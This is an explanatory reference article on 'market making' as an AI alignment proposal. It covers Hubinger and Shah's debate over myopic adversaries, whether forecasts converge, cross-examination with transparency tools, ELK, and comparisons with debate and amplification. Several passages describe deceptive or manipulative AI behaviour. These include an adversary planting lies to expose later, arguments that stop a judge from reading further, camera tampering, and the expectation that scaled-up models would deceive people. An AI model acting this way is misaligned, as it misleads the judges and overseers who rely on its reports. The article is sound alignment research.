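With 100 coins, 50 of them heads, and ten arguments, the predictor's best first forecast of the judge's answer is 50. The forecast rises by 0.45 if the first coin shows heads and falls by the same amount if it shows tails. The shift grows to about 0.5 by the tenth coin. The adversary therefore gets a steady reward (measured here in heads) even when the predictor has the result of every coin, because the predictor cannot determine which coins the judge will see. The forecast can also be far from the truth.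 If 70 coins had come up heads, the best forecast would be 52, since the judge would see seven heads on average in ten coins and add 45 for the other 90.

This example requires more coins than the transcript can hold. Shah was less sure what would happen when every coin fits, but thought the adversary might still sometimes say nothing. The smallest such case has one coin, which came up heads. The judge answers 1 after seeing it and 0.5 otherwise. An adversary that always reveals the coin earns nothing, because the predictor forecasts 1 from the start. If it reveals the coin half the time, the predictor's best forecast is 0.75, and the adversary earns 0.25 whether or not it reveals the coin.

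Hubinger replied that an adversary that randomises in this way is not myopic in the sense he needs. It randomises to reduce the accuracy of a predictor that has learned its policy, so it is considering how its policy shaped the predictor. A properly myopic adversary would take the predictor as given and choose the argument with the highest reward. He compared this to causal decision theory, in which an agent compares actions only by what they would cause. Other decision theories also consider that someone may already have predicted the agent's policy and acted on it. Hubinger added that a model using those theories could be deceptive even with a myopic objective.

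Shah answered that this was the part of training he expected to break. He guessed that in the coin example the procedure would not converge to the truth, even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He had already pointed out that the adversary's optimisation problem is not well-posed. Its arguments change the transcript it will face in the next round, yet it is trained to ignore that effect, so this is neither a standard reinforcement-learning problem nor a two-player game. Debate, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, and he thought one could prove that self-play converges to an equilibrium there. He said he might write some simple code to test the coin example.

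Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about how often the problem would arise. Shah said it arises if the adversary can always say something that changes the judge's answer, whatever the judge currently believes. In his example, the adversary claims that it sampled two of 100 numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and concluded that all 100 add up to about 2,500. In fact, it picked two of the largest, and the true total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that the adversary gains nothing from such a trick in the long run if a further argument can expose it. Shah answered that this holds only if the transcript has room for all the arguments.

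### What happens at the last argument

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, tests Hubinger's reply on a small example. The transcript contains an argument A, and there is time for one more. The judge will answer 0.9 if the adversary adds nothing and 0.6 if it presents a counterargument B. The adversary is fully myopic, as Hubinger wants. It takes the current forecast as given and chooses the option with the larger immediate reward, which is the distance between the forecast and the judge's answer.

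| Forecast after A | Payment for silence | Payment for B | Adversary's best choice | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | Silence | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | B | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Either | 0.9 or 0.6 |

If the predictor forecasts 0.6, the adversary gets more reward by staying silent, and the judge answers 0.9. If it forecasts 0.9, the adversary gets more reward by presenting B, and the judge answers 0.6. The only stable forecast is 0.75, where the adversary gets the same reward either way, and it is correct on average only if the adversary presents B exactly half the time. The judge never answers 0.75, and would answer 0.6 after hearing everything.

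This adversary never considers how its policy affected the predictor, so Hubinger's definition of myopia does not rule the problem out. Shah's single-coin example works the same way, because once the forecast is 1, the adversary gets a reward of 0.5 for staying silent and nothing for revealing the coin. Rewarding the adversary by KL divergence barely helps, since it moves the point where training settles from 0.75 to about 0.76. Forbidding silence wouldn't help either, because the adversary could restate A.

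More rounds do help. With two rounds left after A, silence leads to the position above, where the forecast is 0.75, while B takes the forecast to 0.6. The adversary is indifferent halfway between them, at 0.675, and again it presents B half the time. Each extra round halves the remaining error, so with n rounds left the forecast is:

forecast = 0.6 + 0.3 / 2ⁿ

With ten rounds left, this is 0.6003, which is almost exactly correct. The predictor's first forecast could therefore be accurate even though the last step never settles, because B almost always appears at some point. But the adversary's reward shrinks just as fast. With ten rounds left, it is about 0.0003 for either choice, and ordinary training noise would probably obscure so small a difference.

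The halving also depends on there being no reply to B that changes the judge's belief. If some reply brings the judge back to 0.9, a reply to that one returns them to 0.6, and so on without end, then the last argument determines the answer. The forecast is 0.75 in every round up to the last, however many rounds there are. This matches Shah's condition that the adversary can always say something that changes the judge's answer. Debates about politics and ethics may often be like this, at least when the arguments are short enough for a judge to have time to read.

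Shah objects that market making is not a well-posed game. One answer is to treat the adversary in each round as a separate player who cares only about that round's payment. If the number of rounds is fixed and each player can randomise over a finite list of arguments, standard theorems guarantee at least one equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists is a harder question when traders are far-sighted. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) described it as an open question whether the equilibria that economists usually study always exist in prediction markets.

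Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it. If the developers trained each model fully against the other in turn, the forecast in the example would swing between 0.6 and 0.9 forever, much like the hospital's forecast. Small simultaneous updates can instead bring it gradually to 0.75, because the predictor's loss pulls the forecast towards the average of the judge's answers. This calculation covers only two possible moves, so it doesn't show that training two large language models would also converge.

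### Stopping at convergence

Hubinger told a commenter that he had in mind ending a run when it converged. No round would then be known in advance to be the last, but this may not solve the problem of the last argument. In the example, a run that ended only after B had appeared would give the right answer, because the adversary would have nothing left to gain. But the developers cannot tell whether a silent adversary has run out of arguments or is holding B back.

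The stopping rule can even create a new self-defeating forecast. Suppose a run ends as soon as the forecast stays the same for one round. The forecast after A is 0.6, and the adversary then says nothing. If the next forecast is also 0.6, the run ends and the judge answers 0.9 without seeing B, so the forecast is wrong. If the next forecast is 0.9, the run continues, the adversary earns 0.3 by presenting B, and the judge answers 0.6, so that forecast is wrong.

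A forecast can also stop changing while the judge's answer still varies. When every argument has a reply, the forecast stays at 0.75 and passes any convergence test, including the 0.2 window that Gho and colleagues used. But the judge will answer either 0.9 or 0.6, depending on when the run ends. Developers could check for this by continuing some runs past the stopping point and seeing whether the judge's answers still vary.

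A non-myopic adversary makes the problem worse. The run lasts as long as the forecast keeps changing, so the adversary could keep earning reward by prolonging those changes. Stopping at convergence would then encourage the slow release of evidence that Christiano worried about.

Some questions may not converge in any practical number of rounds. The same commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people have debated for centuries without settling. Developers could discard questions that take too long during training and hope that the predictor generalizes to harder ones. But a model that learned to predict the judge's belief after a fixed number of rounds, larger than any training question needed, would fit the training data as well as one that predicted the belief at convergence. The two models would give different answers only on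 questions harder than any in the training data, where developers would have no settled judgment to check them against. Hubinger would call the fixed-round model an inner alignment failure, although he admitted the distinction was murky and said that what a real network would do depends on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows.

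## Is the belief that survives every argument the right one?

If training succeeds, the predictor's first forecast matches what the judge would believe after reading every argument the adversary could make. Hubinger treats this forecast as an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium. In philosophy, the term usually describes someone who has adjusted their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The market-making version is more passive, since the judge reads arguments the adversary has selected, and the belief counts as settled once no further argument changes it. Shah pointed out that the adversary looks for the arguments that will push the judge furthest in some direction, rather than the most relevant ones.

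A belief can be settled in this sense and still be false. Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and the adversary shows that patients who finished the course lived longer than those who didn't. The correct reply is that patients had to stay alive to finish the course, so the comparison doesn't show that the drug works. A judge who doesn't understand this reply may still assign a probability of 0.9 to the drug working, whatever else they read. A predictor that forecasts 0.9 for this judge then has the lowest loss it can get, and the developers couldn't detect the mistake from either the loss or the stability of the forecast.

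### Two positions or all of them

Hubinger argues in *AI safety via market making* that this target is nevertheless at least as good as the one debate aims for. In a debate, each model defends one answer, so the judge hears the best arguments for the two most convincing answers. In market making, the adversary can earn reward by arguing for any answer the predictor has underrated. The final belief should therefore hold up against the arguments for every convincing position, which would bring it closer to a real reflective equilibrium.

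The difference between debate and market making matters when a judge's preference depends on which answers they compare. Suppose a judge prefers policy A after hearing the cases for A and B, B after hearing the cases for B and C, and C after hearing the cases for C and A. The winner of a debate then depends on which two policies the models defend, and the judge would have preferred the third policy to the winner. A market-making judge would read all three cases together. This advantage disappears for yes-or-no questions, which have only two positions, and when the transcript is too short to hold every case.

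Hubinger told a commenter that the market-making equilibrium was probably better than debate's for this reason, though he didn't believe this very strongly. He was also unsure whether the judge's answer at convergence would be good at all. He acknowledges that in market making, as in debate, people may find some false argument more convincing than any true one, even after hearing all the counterarguments. Adding more positions helps only if one of them supplies an argument that changes the judge's mind.

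### How well do people resist false arguments?

Recent experiments have measured how far language models can move people towards false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the same model argue for some conspiracy theories and against others. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with the model. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

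The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The true side had an advantage only among the largest changes, with arguments against the theory moving 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

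*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that two models that tried to mislead participants reduced the participants' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group.

Current models are more persuasive than the most skilled human persuaders, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured people's agreement with a policy position before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Language models moved attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters included four world champions, had researched the topics in advance and could win cash bonuses.

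The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%.

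Participants barely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem for a judge who has only their own reading to rely on. A per-step myopic adversary has an incentive to put everything that helps its case into a single argument, and these results suggest that an argument with many claims would persuade well even if many of them were false. Limiting the length of arguments would help, but it might separate evidence that the judge needs to see together.

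In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether human judges learn with practice to discount an unreliable source. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, discussed several of the questions with a model, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

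Market making is meant for questions on which nobody can give the judge this feedback. Developers could train judges on questions with known answers, but the judges would have to apply what they learned to harder questions. Jones and colleagues also found that arguing for the truth made models more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. A judge who needs help with a question is unlikely to start out that confident.

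These experiments may overstate or understate the danger in market making. Participants heard only one side before the researchers measured their answers, whereas a market-making judge would also read any reply that moved the forecast. The results therefore show that false arguments can persuade people, but not that the resulting beliefs would survive a good rebuttal. The models could also adapt to each person during the conversation, which an adversary can't do when the judge only reads at the end. On the policy questions Hackenburg's team used, a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. But an adversary trained over many runs to move a forecast might become more persuasive than models that were only instructed to persuade.

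The timing of the judge's answer matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Market making scores the predictor against what the judge believes immediately after reading. If most of the change in belief fades, the predictor is learning to forecast a temporary belief, which is hard to call a reflective equilibrium. Developers could ask the judge again months later, but each training run would then take months.

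### Cross-examination

Hubinger's main remedy for false arguments is cross-examination, which he borrows from debate. The developers save a copy of the adversary as it was when it wrote each argument. In later rounds, the adversary can question these copies or use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network is computing.

Shah's example of the 100 numbers, in which the adversary falsely claims to have picked two at random, shows how this would work.

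1. The forecast is 1,000 before the claim and 2,500 after it, so the adversary earns a large reward.
2. In the next round, the adversary questions the saved copy about how it chose the numbers, or inspects the copy's internal workings for signs of a deliberate choice.
3. It adds what it found to the transcript. The judge should now disregard the claim, so the forecast returns to about 1,000. If the reward is the distance moved, the adversary earns as much for exposing the lie as it did for telling it.
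4. Over many runs, the predictor learns that such lies always come out and no longer raises its forecast in response. Lying then earns nothing.

Until the last step, the same model is rewarded both for telling a lie and for exposing it. A far-sighted adversary could therefore plant lies to expose later, though a myopic one wouldn't plan ahead like this. Cross-examination thus gives developers another reason to make sure the adversary is myopic.

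It also depends heavily on the transparency tools. Questioning works if the saved copy contradicts itself, but a capable liar can stay consistent. The tools would then have to show that the network represented the claim as false while writing it. If they worked only 90% of the time, the right forecast after a rare lie of this kind would be 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 1,150, so the lie would still earn some reward. Hubinger says only that the method should discourage lies that would get caught, and he hopes that includes all of them. In any case, nobody would have time to expose a lie told in the last round.

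The tools could also miss false statements that are not lies. A language model may invent a statistic without representing it as either true or false, and inspecting the model would then reveal no deception. The next argument would have to show by other means that the statistic was wrong.

Misleading arguments can also consist mostly of true statements. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model, now with its normal safeguards, to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the fact-check rated 5.9% of its claims false, down from 22.8% in the previous experiment without this instruction. It increased belief in the theories by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. Requiring accuracy therefore gave the truth a large advantage. But the model still increased belief in theories that were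 mostly false, and because few of its claims were false, a perfect lie detector would miss much of this. Developers of a market-making system also couldn't rely on a simple instruction to be accurate, because training would reward the adversary for ignoring it whenever a false claim moved the forecast further.

The third step, in which the judge disregards an exposed lie, has better support. In the first experiment, after the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. But a market-making judge would have no such assurance from researchers, and would have to decide whether to believe an accusation from the same model that told the lie.

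The fall below the starting point is also a complication, because in Hubinger's account an exposed lie leaves the forecast where it was before. If exposure makes people doubt a position more than they did at first, a bad argument for a true position could permanently reduce belief in it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the correction also gave participants evidence against the theory, which may explain the extra fall.

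Cross-examination checks only the adversary. Hubinger notes that it does nothing to stop the predictor from becoming deceptive, so he adds the separate oversight term to the predictor's loss.

### Arguments that stop the judge from reading

The commenter Ofer described an argument that could defeat any later rebuttal. Suppose the adversary's first argument changes the judge's answer as much as possible and also persuades the judge to ignore the rest of the transcript. Nothing written afterwards can affect the answer, so every later forecast equals the judge's final belief. The run has converged, and the adversary has earned the largest reward it could, given the first forecast.

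This is the same situation as the counterargument B in the earlier calculation, which no reply could undo. Say the judge would end at 0.8 after reading everything else, but the manipulative argument takes them to 0.1 for good. With n rounds left, the forecast settles at:

forecast = 0.1 + 0.7 / 2ⁿ

With ten rounds left, this is 0.1007. Extra rounds brought the forecast in the earlier example closer to what the judge would believe after hearing everything, but here they bring it closer to the manipulated answer because they give the adversary more chances to use the argument.

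Another commenter gave a blunter version, in which the message is "Run out of the room!" The judge leaves and reads nothing more, so the forecast is stable. He added that no real person would have to leave, since the predictor would only need to forecast that the judge would.

Developers can prevent the literal version by requiring the judge to read everything, testing them on the later arguments, or showing different judges the arguments in different orders. It is harder to prevent an argument that convinces the judge that everything after it is a trick. The judge would then read the later arguments but give them no weight, even a cross-examination that exposed the first one. Ofer later added that such problems seem to apply to debate too, so they are not a reason to prefer debate over market making.

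### Questions that need longer reflection than any in training

The judge in 1690 would need far longer than any training run to settle the question about liberal democracy. The commenter who raised it noted that people still don't fully understand, for example, whether it is rational to vote or what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech. If the run stopped after a fixed number of arguments, the judge's answer might be almost random, depending on their background and psychology. Remaining uncertain would do less harm, but most people find that difficult.

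The commenter then asked what an AI adviser would do in an urgent modern case. People might have to decide quickly whether to join a system of government run by AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence trying to extort most of their resources. They ask their adviser, but reaching a settled view might take orders of magnitude longer than anything in its training.

Hubinger's first guess was again that a model built by simply scaling up current methods would try to deceive people. If it didn't, he expected it to pursue some strange proxy for the goal and not really try to report the judge's equilibrium. If it did try to report the judge's belief after some number of steps, he guessed that the simplest such model would have no fixed cutoff and might instead average the judge's beliefs over different numbers of steps, giving exponentially less weight to beliefs reached after more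 steps.

Even this last and most favourable case could give a poor answer. Suppose the judge would believe "yes" with probability 0.9 for the first 40 steps of reflection and 0.2 from then on. If the average gives each step 5% less weight than the one before, the first 40 steps get about 87% of the total weight. The model would then output 0.81, almost all of which comes from beliefs the judge would later abandon.

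Hubinger agreed that the problem deserved serious attention. Ideally, he said, people would avoid irreversible decisions while they were still working things out, for example by waiting a long time before building an AI with the authority to govern, though he accepted that this might not be realistic. He also hoped that more capable AI would solve the problem, if developers could turn an untrusted system into one that honestly reported everything it knew. People's decisions would then improve as the system did.

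### What the judge would say and what the model knows

Market making trains a predictor to report what the judge would believe, so the predictor is not such a system. In 2021, Christiano worked on this difference in models that learn to answer questions from people's answers. The developers want the model to answer honestly, which he calls the intended policy, but it may learn the "instrumental policy" of saying whatever a human would say.

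In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental policy. If people make predictable errors in the training answers, a model that reproduces those errors gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. A model that already has to predict humans can also reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly may require new machinery to translate what it knows into ordinary language.

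Christiano's attempted fix labelled answers with a second, more complex process that could catch errors made by a simpler one. He didn't think he had succeeded, though he was fairly optimistic that some approach could deal with both problems. Hubinger worked on the proposal with him, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) describes many problems with it and ways to patch some of them.

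Both of Christiano's reasons apply to market making by design. The predictor's loss is lowest when it reproduces the judge's errors, and it has to learn to predict the judge. Market making deliberately trains for what Christiano was trying to avoid, and relies on the adversary's arguments to make the judge's answer worth predicting.

Those arguments may not be enough when the judge cannot check the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, so the predicted footage would look fine even though the outcome was terrible. The model may contain information about the real outcome that the footage doesn't show.

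The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem with two cases in which a camera shows a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond is there in the first case and gone in the second, but the footage looks the same. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person watching the footage would give, which is that the diamond is there in both cases. A "direct translator" answers from the model's own information, so its answer in the second case is that the diamond is gone.

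In market making, the adversary could tell the judge that someone had taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. But it could write the same words if the diamond were still there, and the judge has no way to tell the two cases apart. The judge will therefore either believe the claim in both cases or reject it in both. If the two cases are equally common, the predictor can forecast the judge's answers perfectly and still be wrong about the diamond half the time.

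Cross-examination could help because the adversary's internal state would differ between the two cases, even though the footage is the same. If transparency tools could reliably show the judge whether the adversary represented the diamond as missing, the judge's answer and the forecast would both depend on the facts.

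## How does market making compare with debate and amplification?

Market making, debate and amplification all use a person's limited judgment to train a model on questions the person could not answer alone. They differ mainly in how much of the answer the person has to work out.

| | Market making | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | A predictor and an adversary | Two debaters, usually copies of one model | One model, which also assists the human |
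| Reward | Predictor: accuracy about the judge's final answer. Adversary: size of the change in the forecast | Winning the debate, at the other debater's expense | Matching the answer the human gives with the model's help |
| What the person does | Reads all the arguments and reaches an answer | Decides which debater gave the most true and useful information | Splits the question into sub-questions and combines the replies |
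| What users get | The predictor's first forecast | A debater's opening answer | The model's answer |

The last column describes imitative amplification. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answers with the model's help. Hubinger guessed in *AI safety via market making* that market making would be more competitive than imitative amplification and better outer aligned than approval-based amplification.

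Irving and colleagues note that a deployed debater can stop after its opening answer, although it could also simulate a debate to improve that answer.

### Adding numbers with a weak judge

Shah liked the simplicity of market making but thought it would be less competitive than debate. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments in the transcript. His example was a judge who must sum a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time.

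Take the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, which adds up to 31. In a debate, the honest debater says 31 and the other says 33. They then narrow down their disagreement:

1. The honest debater says the two halves of the list add up to 9 and 22. The other debater needs subtotals that make 33, and says 9 and 24.
2. They agree about the first half, so they turn to 5, 9, 2, 6. The honest debater splits it into 14 and 8, and the other into 14 and 10.
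3. They now disagree only about 2 + 6. The judge adds these two numbers, gets 8, and declares the honest debater the winner.

Each step halves the part of the list in dispute, so eight numbers take three steps and a million take about 20. The transcript grows with the logarithm of N, the length of the list. The judge accepts that the first half makes 9 without checking it, because both debaters say so and either would have gained by contesting a mistake.

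Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below some limit. About 10³⁰ numbers have up to 100 binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime needs only about 100 halvings. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then checks whether a single number is prime.

A market-making judge cannot take this shortcut. If the adversary writes that the halves add up to 9 and 22, the judge can confirm that 9 + 22 = 31 but has no reason to believe the 22. The adversary might just as well have written 24. It therefore has to show every addition:

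3 + 1 = 4, 4 + 1 = 5, 5 + 9 = 14, 2 + 6 = 8, 4 + 5 = 9, 14 + 8 = 22, 9 + 22 = 31

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, and adding a million takes 999,999. Shah concluded that market making could answer fewer hard questions than debate if its transcripts were the same length, and would cost more to train if they were much longer.

### Citing the predictor's own answers

Hubinger called this a very good point, and replied that the adversary could avoid the long transcript by quoting the predictor. This is why he gave the adversary access to the predictor. The judge in his reply accepts only two kinds of argument:

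- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

He then proves by induction that the predictor's forecasts must all be correct if no acceptable argument can change them. For a list with one number, the only acceptable argument gives that number, so the adversary could correct any wrong forecast and earn a reward. The next step assumes that the predictor is right about every list with fewer than n numbers. For a list of n numbers, the only acceptable argument cites the predictor's answers for the two halves, which are correct by assumption. The judge can add them, so the adversary could again correct any wrong forecast. The predictor must therefore be right about lists of n numbers too.

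In the example, the predictor first has to be right about the eight single numbers. The judge's additions then force it to answer 4, 5, 14 and 8 for the pairs, 9 and 22 for the halves, and 31 for the whole list. The transcript for the whole list contains one argument, "9 and 22, so 31", and would still contain only one if the list had a million numbers.

The proof holds only if the adversary makes one of the acceptable arguments every time. If it could stay silent and leave the judge to guess, silence would earn it a reward once the predictor forecast 31, as in the earlier example with counterargument B. This is easy to prevent here because the judge can recognise an acceptable argument by its form and the developers can discard any run without one, but arguments about open-ended questions have no such fixed forms.

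### The resemblance to amplification

With citations, market making becomes very similar to amplification. In imitative amplification, the model's loss is lowest when its answer to each question equals the answer the human gives with the model's help. In market making, the predictor's loss is lowest when its forecast for each question equals the answer the judge gives after reading an argument that quotes the predictor. For the list of numbers, both conditions require the answer for the whole list to equal the sum of the answers for its halves.

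The main difference between market making and amplification is that the adversary, rather than the human, looks for a useful way to divide the question into sub-questions. The adversary can try divisions that would never occur to the human, but it also gains by quoting the predictor's worst mistakes whenever the judge will believe them.

Shah objected that Hubinger's reply requires the judge to trust the predictor on questions the judge cannot check. Early in training, many of the predictor's answers will be nonsense, and the judge will give feedback as though they were correct. Hubinger suggested that when an argument cites a sub-question, the developers could sometimes run the whole procedure on that sub-question too. This would correct a bad answer if the judge can get the sub-question right, which depends on what the arguments about it cite in turn.

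### Circular support

Shah gave an example of what could go wrong. Suppose the predictor answers that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Both answers are false, but each supports the other, so an adversary can defend either one by quoting the predictor's answer to the other. A judge would spot the mistake here, so Shah asked the reader to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can follow each algebraic step but cannot check the result.

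Hubinger's proof rules this out because the judge accepts only arguments that cite shorter lists, so every chain of citations ends at a single number the judge can read. Hubinger thought a judge could in theory arrange this for any question a computer could answer. Shah replied that people won't manage it in practice, and compared the claim to saying that a person could in theory provide a reward that captures everything they want.

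Shah also argued that the problem might not matter much, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and the predictor's mistakes are very unlikely to block all of them. An adversary could break the circle above by quoting the predictor's answer that 3 + 5 = 8, which implies that 8 − 5 = 3. The judge would then have two valid-looking arguments for different answers and would need some reason to prefer the adversary's. Shah and Hubinger both said they would like to see experiments.

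Another commenter suggested such a reason. A judge who understands the training should know that a partly trained predictor is more reliable on simpler questions, and should give more weight to arguments that cite its answers to them. If the predictor gives 143 as the sum of all but the last number in a list, and the last number is 12, then 155 is a more convincing total than one reached by subtracting from the sum of an even longer list. Correct answers would then spread from easy questions to harder ones.

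Amplification can go wrong in the same way. In Shah's example, a person in the HCH tree has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a copy for 2 × 100. That copy asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third, who has no one left to ask, guesses 150. The guess passes back up the chain and becomes the final answer. Adding more copies does not help if they keep dividing the question this way, because none of them can see that someone above them has already asked it. Hubinger agreed that amplification also needs sub-questions that are smaller than the original question. Without them, several sets of answers could each be self-consistent, and whatever part of the training process happened to select one would strongly influence the result.

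Debate has some protection against circular arguments, because the transcript shows the whole path from the original claim to the current one. If a debater defends a claim by appealing to the same claim, the opponent can point this out. This doesn't work when the circle is longer than the transcript. Shah hoped that such debates would end in a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest side, or that a debater could win by saying early on that the debate could not be settled in the time allowed.

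A commenter proposed that debaters lose some of their score each time they ask to examine a claim more closely. The judge would accept a disputed claim only if the debate reached something the judge could check. A debater with a sound argument would take the penalty a few times and then win, while one with a circular argument would keep taking it without reaching anything the judge could check. Developers could not simply add this penalty to market making, because it relies on a second debater to dispute the claim.

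### Questions with no smaller case

The commenter who hoped that correct answers would spread from simpler questions to harder ones conceded that this seems much less natural outside calculation, where it may not be obvious which questions are simpler. Shah said this was his main point.

Suppose a historian asks whether a medieval chronicle is reliable. The adversary argues that it is, because it agrees with a second chronicle that the predictor rates as reliable. When someone asks about the second chronicle, the adversary cites its agreement with the first. Neither question is smaller than the other. A judge who refused all such arguments would ignore evidence, because two independent accounts that agree support each other. The judge would have to find out whether one chronicler had copied from the other, which no rule about the form of an argument can settle.

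Many of the questions that people would most like to ask an advanced AI can't be split into independent parts the way adding up a list can. For example, whether a law would work depends on how people would respond to it, which depends partly on whether they expect it to work. For such questions, citations still let the adversary bring in more information than a transcript could otherwise hold, but Hubinger's proof does not guarantee that the answer is right.

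### Errors that add up

Even when every question has smaller parts, the predictor will make some mistakes. Suppose that its answer about a list is right only if it was right about both halves and makes no new mistake in learning their sum. If it makes a new mistake 1% of the time, independently for each list, the chance of a correct answer for N numbers is:

0.99^(2N − 1)

The exponent is the number of answers in the tree, which has N single numbers at the bottom and N − 1 sums above them. The chance that all the answers are correct is 86% for a list of eight numbers and 28% for 64. For 512 numbers, the tree has 1,023 answers and the chance is about 0.003%. Raising it to 90% would require a predictor that makes a new mistake only about once in 10,000 answers.

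A commenter objected to Hubinger's proof because, if the predictor is right only some of the time, a long chain of citations will probably contain a mistake, and training may then penalise the correct answer. The commenter wanted a guarantee that training gives a reasonable signal for some class of questions even while the model is imperfect. Hubinger replied that he had shown something like this, but only in the limit of infinite training data.

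The calculation is probably too pessimistic about short lists, since the judge's corrections reach them most directly and the predictor should learn them almost perfectly. The calculation applies equally to amplification, which uses the same tree of answers, but a debate follows only one path down the tree. With a list of 512 numbers, an honest debater has to state the total and at most two subtotals at each of nine levels, which makes at most 19 answers. At a 1% error rate, all 19 are correct about 83% of the time. The judge then checks the last disputed sum directly, so the result doesn't depend on the model's answers about the rest of the list.

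### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with their length. Time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For a problem of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as a rough guide to what is practical to compute.

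Irving and colleagues applied this theory to debate by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program and assuming that the debaters play perfectly. A single speaker can give the judge a proof to check, which is enough to solve any problem in NP. With two speakers, the first needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each extra round adds another layer of replies. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can solve every problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

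Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020) extends the comparison to other schemes. It assumes that the human can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time and nothing harder, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the human can question them during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to verify the answers.

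Each class in the table contains the ones above it, and the results are as of the end of July 2020. The entry for NP is Shah's informal estimate.

| Class | Problems in it | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| NP | A "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Market making without citations |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Debate |
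| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time | Market making with citations; amplification |
| NEXP | A "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Some program always gives the right answer eventually | Market making with pointers; amplification with pointers |

The proof for EXP works much like the one for the list of numbers. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Suppose a program takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. No judge could read a record of all of them, but each step's number has at most 31 digits, so the judge can at least read a question about a single step.

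The judge accepts an answer about what the machine is doing after a given step only if it follows from the predictor's answers about the step before. To check this, the judge needs to know the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head and the symbols on either side, because the head moves at most one place at a time. Since the judge already knows how the machine starts, it follows by induction that a predictor that no acceptable argument can correct must be right about every step. To answer the original question, the adversary names a step at which the machine has stopped and given its verdict.

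To reach R, the models and the judge use pointers, which are short references to stored text of any length. The adversary can then refer to a whole tape, and the judge can follow the pointer and read only the part near the head. The length of the tape and the number of steps no longer limit the proof, so it covers any program that eventually stops. Shah's summary adds the condition that nobody can tamper with the text behind the pointers. If the adversary could change that text after the judge had looked, the judge's checks would be worthless.

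Hubinger's first post placed amplification without pointers at PSPACE, which made market making look stronger. A commenter soon sketched a proof that amplification also reaches EXP, and Hubinger published his own version on 22 July. His proof uses almost the same strategy as the one for market making, except that the human asks the model about the previous step instead of reading the model's answer in an argument. Amplification also has no adversary to name the step at which the machine stops, so the human asks about a step by which it must have stopped. In these results, market making and amplification reach the same classes both with and without pointers.

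### What the complexity results leave out

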